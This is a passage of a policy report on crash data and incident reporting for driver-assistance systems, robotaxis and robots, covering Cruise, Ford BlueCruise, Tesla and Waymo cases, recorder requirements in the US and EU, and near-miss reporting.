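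Two months earlier, Cruise had agreed in NHTSA's *Consent Order* to pay a $1.5 million civil penalty and to provide extra reports on its mileage, software updates and traffic violations for at least two years. Cruise also corrected four other crash reports that had left out details of what its software did. SFist's *Feds Issue Consent Order to Cruise With $1.5 Million Penalty* (2024) reports a further $112,500 fine from California's Public Utilities Commission and a settlement of $8 million to $12 million for the injured woman. The three penalties total about $2.1 million.

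At today's maximum daily rate, the fine for leaving one report uncorrected from 3 October to 3 November, and the other from 11 October to 3 November, would be about $1.5 million. The penalty was therefore close to the most NHTSA could impose for those two reports alone, but it was small for a company owned by General Motors.

A more specific form would have made the omission harder. If it had included the question "Did the vehicle move again after first stopping?", Cruise would have had to answer yes or lie. Regulators also need to specify the video they want. California's Department of Motor Vehicles asked for nine camera views of the crash, and Cruise first showed it a version with six. The missing views included those from the low front cameras, which showed the impact and the dragging most clearly.

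### Crashes that manufacturers miss

Ford had trouble finding out about crashes at all. According to the NTSB, Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later, from a post on an online forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash about a month later, when NTSB investigators contacted it. Ford's cars sent the company data on speed and BlueCruise use, but not on airbag deployment. In Philadelphia, the car automatically called 911, but the crash data it sent to Ford didn't include whether BlueCruise was on.

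The SGO doesn't require companies to look for crashes, so a carmaker whose cars don't send crash data has less to disclose. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 Level 2 crashes, about 85% of the total, and no other carmaker reported more than 99. Tesla learned of 83% of its crashes from data sent by its cars. Without those, it would still have reported about 415, four times as many as the next company, so better crash detection doesn't seem to explain the whole gap. Tesla's drivers may also use the system for more miles or crash more often per mile, but the reports don't include the mileage needed to tell which.

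Even Tesla's count is probably too low. The company told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from consistently identifying crashes with Full Self-Driving on, so the agency suspects under-reporting for parts of the period it examined. Tesla reported the fatal Arizona crash of 28 November 2023 on 27 June 2024, almost seven months later. The report may still have been on time, because the deadline depends on when Tesla learned of the crash.

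### What the NTSB wants cars to record

In letters sent in April, the NTSB (2026) asked NHTSA for two changes to new cars capable of Level 2 automation. The cars should automatically notify the manufacturer of any crash that the SGO covers. They should also record whether the automation was available and engaged, whether it rejected an attempt to engage it, what alerts it gave the driver, and any faults in its safety systems.

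These changes would let investigators determine whether BlueCruise was on without having to rely on Ford, as the police and the NTSB did in both crashes. But the NTSB's minimum list doesn't include what the car detected. In Philadelphia, the car reported no fault, so a recorder limited to that list might have shown only that BlueCruise was on and that the car requested a collision warning at the last moment. It would not have shown that the software first reported the stopped Elantra 0.4 seconds before impact.

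In 2017, after the first fatal Level 2 crash, the NTSB asked for standard data on automated driving. It has since closed those requests, judging the responses unacceptable. In December 2024, NHTSA extended the recording period for ordinary crash recorders from 5 seconds to 20 and raised the rate from two samples a second to ten. The agency didn't add any data on automation, and in 2025 it dropped a plan to consider doing so. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2025), published that November, proposes revising the 2024 rule after petitions to reconsider it.

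### Rules in Europe

The European Union has required crash recorders in new car models since July 2022 and in all new cars since July 2024. These must record the state of safety systems such as emergency braking and automatic steering. The NTSB argues that this also captures Level 2 automation.

Rules for more automated vehicles go further. UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane, requires a log of when the system was on, when it asked the driver to take over and when it began an emergency manoeuvre. Investigators must also be able to identify the software version. Germany's 2021 law on driverless vehicles requires records of commands sent to the car from outside, and it covers near-accidents as well as crashes. Neither requires a record of the successive categories and predicted paths that made the Tempe crash traceable.

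The EU's AI Act separately requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health or property. They must notify the authorities within 15 days of learning of the incident, or 10 if someone has died. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. The Act leaves most requirements for cars to vehicle-approval law, and it would cover a robot only if its AI counts as high-risk.

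The AI Act's reporting duty depends on a link between the AI system and the harm, whereas the SGO requires only that the system was on shortly before the crash. The SGO's test is better for discovering perception errors. Under the AI Act's test, a company could sincerely blame the distracted driver in San Antonio, or the Nissan that threw the pedestrian into the Cruise car's path, and conclude that its software had not caused the harm.

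### What the record should include

The crashes in earlier sections suggest the following list. Each item would help investigators answer a question that arose in a real case.

| What to record | Failure that shows why |
|---|---|
| Each category the software gave an object, with its confidence | Philadelphia: the software reported a stationary vehicle with confidence 0, but emergency braking required 5 |
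| Each time the software discarded an object's tracking history | Tempe: this kept returning Herzberg's predicted path to "static" |
| Predicted paths, and what the planner compared them with | San Francisco: the planner ignored the coming collision in the next lane |
| Actions that a rule withheld, and for how long | Tempe: action suppression delayed any braking by a second |
| When the system requested each alert, and when the driver received it | Philadelphia: the car requested a collision warning, but nobody knows whether the driver got it |
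| Where the supervisor looked, and for how long | San Antonio: looks at the road too short to recognise a stopped car counted as attention |
| Questions to remote staff, the images they had, and their answers | Austin: an agent wrongly answered that a school bus had no active signals |
| Software version and installation date | Tesla: NHTSA did not know which cars had the updated detection system |
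| All movement after the first impact | San Francisco: Cruise left the dragging out of two reports |
| Raw sensor data | Philadelphia: investigators couldn't tell whether the software had discarded earlier radar readings |

The log format matters too. When Ford's software detected no vehicle ahead, its log still listed the vehicle type as "moving", because that was the default. Someone reading that column alone might conclude that the car was following traffic.

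The recording also has to cover enough time. Ford's two-second recording in Philadelphia was too short to show when the car ahead had changed lanes. A recording that started five seconds before impact would have missed the first detection of Herzberg, at 5.6 seconds, and one that started 20 seconds before impact would have missed the first distraction alert in San Antonio, at 29 seconds. Cruise's car first detected the pedestrian 38.3 seconds before hitting her and made its final stop 8.8 seconds after. A one-minute recording that starts 45 seconds before impact would cover all of these events.

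A recorder that takes ten samples a second could miss Cruise's car stopping, because the car set off again after a twentieth of a second. Software should therefore also log each decision as it happens.

A company doesn't need to send all of this within five days. The first report could give the basic facts, confirm that the company has saved the detailed record, and list anything missing. The BlueCruise module in the San Antonio car saved nothing. Ford suggested that the car had suddenly lost power, but its hazard lights were flashing after the crash, and the NTSB never found the reason. Sending a copy of the record to a secure server after a crash would reduce the risk of losing it, although a damaged car may not be able to send one.

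### What would replace these fields in an end-to-end model

A network that turns images directly into movements may have no categories or tracking history to log. Investigators would have to rerun it instead, so the record must preserve its version, its inputs and any random numbers it started from.

The recorded inputs must include every image at the resolution the network received. Ford's module saved one image a second at 120 by 160 pixels, which was enough for investigators to make out a stopped car but would be far too little to rerun a network. Investigators would also need the contents of the network's memory, which replace the log of tracking resets because they show whether the network could still access earlier images of a pedestrian.

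The planned path is still worth recording. If a separate safety system can override the network, the log should include the movement before and after the override, which would reveal a withheld action. If the robot has a language-model planner, the log should include every command the planner sent to the controller. Alerts, the supervisor's attention and remote instructions need the same fields as before.

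Object logs and camera images differ mainly in size. A one-minute log of 100 objects, with 50 numbers per object recorded ten times a second, takes about 12 megabytes. In the same minute, eleven cameras taking ten images a second produce 6,600 images, or 6.6 gigabytes at one megabyte each. A car can easily store that much, but it may have to wait for a good connection to send it.

### Objections to detailed reports

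Detailed logs could reveal trade secrets, such as how far away a company's software can recognise a pedestrian. NHTSA can receive confidential material, but federal law prevents it from passing that material even to state governments. Companies can also redact too much. Smith points out that Cruise blacked out the number of cameras on its car in the published technical analysis. A reasonable compromise is to give investigators the full log and publish the sequence of events without the code or the network. The NTSB's table for Tempe showed how Uber's software failed without giving competitors enough to copy it.

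Privacy is harder to protect. Recording the direction of a driver's gaze is less intrusive than keeping pictures of their face. But in Philadelphia, a picture suggested that the driver was holding a phone, and the gaze data did not. Cars could overwrite such pictures continuously and keep them only after a crash, with access limited to investigators.

Cost is a weaker objection, at least for the reports themselves. NHTSA estimates that each report takes about two hours and that all companies spend a total of 19,208 hours a year on them. It expects 110 companies to report, so the average is about 175 hours per company, or a little over four weeks of one person's work. Adding recorders and data connections to cheaper cars would cost more, but many cars already have both.

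Raw crash counts make companies with better crash detection look worse. If two carmakers each have 100 reportable crashes, but one detects 95 of them and the other 20, the first appears almost five times as dangerous. Dividing by mileage would correct for how much people use each system, but not for the 80 crashes the second company missed. A fair comparison needs both mileage and automatic crash notification. Without them, the counts are useful for finding crashes to investigate but not for ranking manufacturers.

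### Should companies report near misses?

The SGO doesn't require a report when a robotaxi passes a loading school bus without a crash. A media report and the Austin school district revealed Waymo's violations. If a defect causes a collision in one of every 50 dangerous encounters, an average of 49 near misses will precede the first collision. Reports of those near misses could lead to a fix before anyone is hurt.

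Aviation has collected such reports since the 1970s. In the United States, pilots and others send them to NASA, which removes names and has no power to punish anyone. The FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. This gives people a reason to admit mistakes that nobody else noticed.

This reporting model needs changes for automated vehicles. A car's software can record a near miss without anyone having to admit a mistake, as Uber's could have done each time it began action suppression. The company, rather than an individual, decides whether to disclose it. Regulators could waive fines for near misses that a company reports promptly, but they would have to keep the power to order a recall. Otherwise, a company could use reporting to protect a dangerous product.

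NHTSA objects that near-miss reports would add to the burden on companies. If there were ten times as many near misses as there are reports now, and each took two hours to report, companies would spend about 190,000 hours a year on them. Companies could instead send monthly totals for a few clearly defined events, such as emergency braking for a pedestrian or passing a stopped school bus, and keep the detailed logs in case NHTSA asks for them. These totals would leave out any near miss that the software failed to recognise, such as one with a pedestrian the car never detected, so complaints, roadside cameras and police reports would still be needed.

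### Who would investigate a robot?

The NTSB investigates transport accidents, and the SGO covers vehicles made mainly for public roads. Neither would normally apply to a robot arm that injures a warehouse worker or a humanoid that falls on someone at home.

US employers must report a workplace death to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) within eight hours and a hospital admission within 24. OSHA mainly checks whether the employer met its safety duties, which may not require finding out why a robot failed to detect a person. For home products, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) requires companies to report certain dangerous defects, but a company may not recognise a perception error as a defect until several people have been hurt.

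If a company sells the same humanoid to warehouses and households, OSHA might receive a report of one injury and the CPSC a report of another, and neither agency could tell that the same software error caused both. A shared database that identified the robot's software version would help them connect the two injuries. The agencies would also need engineers who could rerun the robot's software, and the power to obtain its logs from the manufacturer, because the employer or family that owns the robot may not have access to them.
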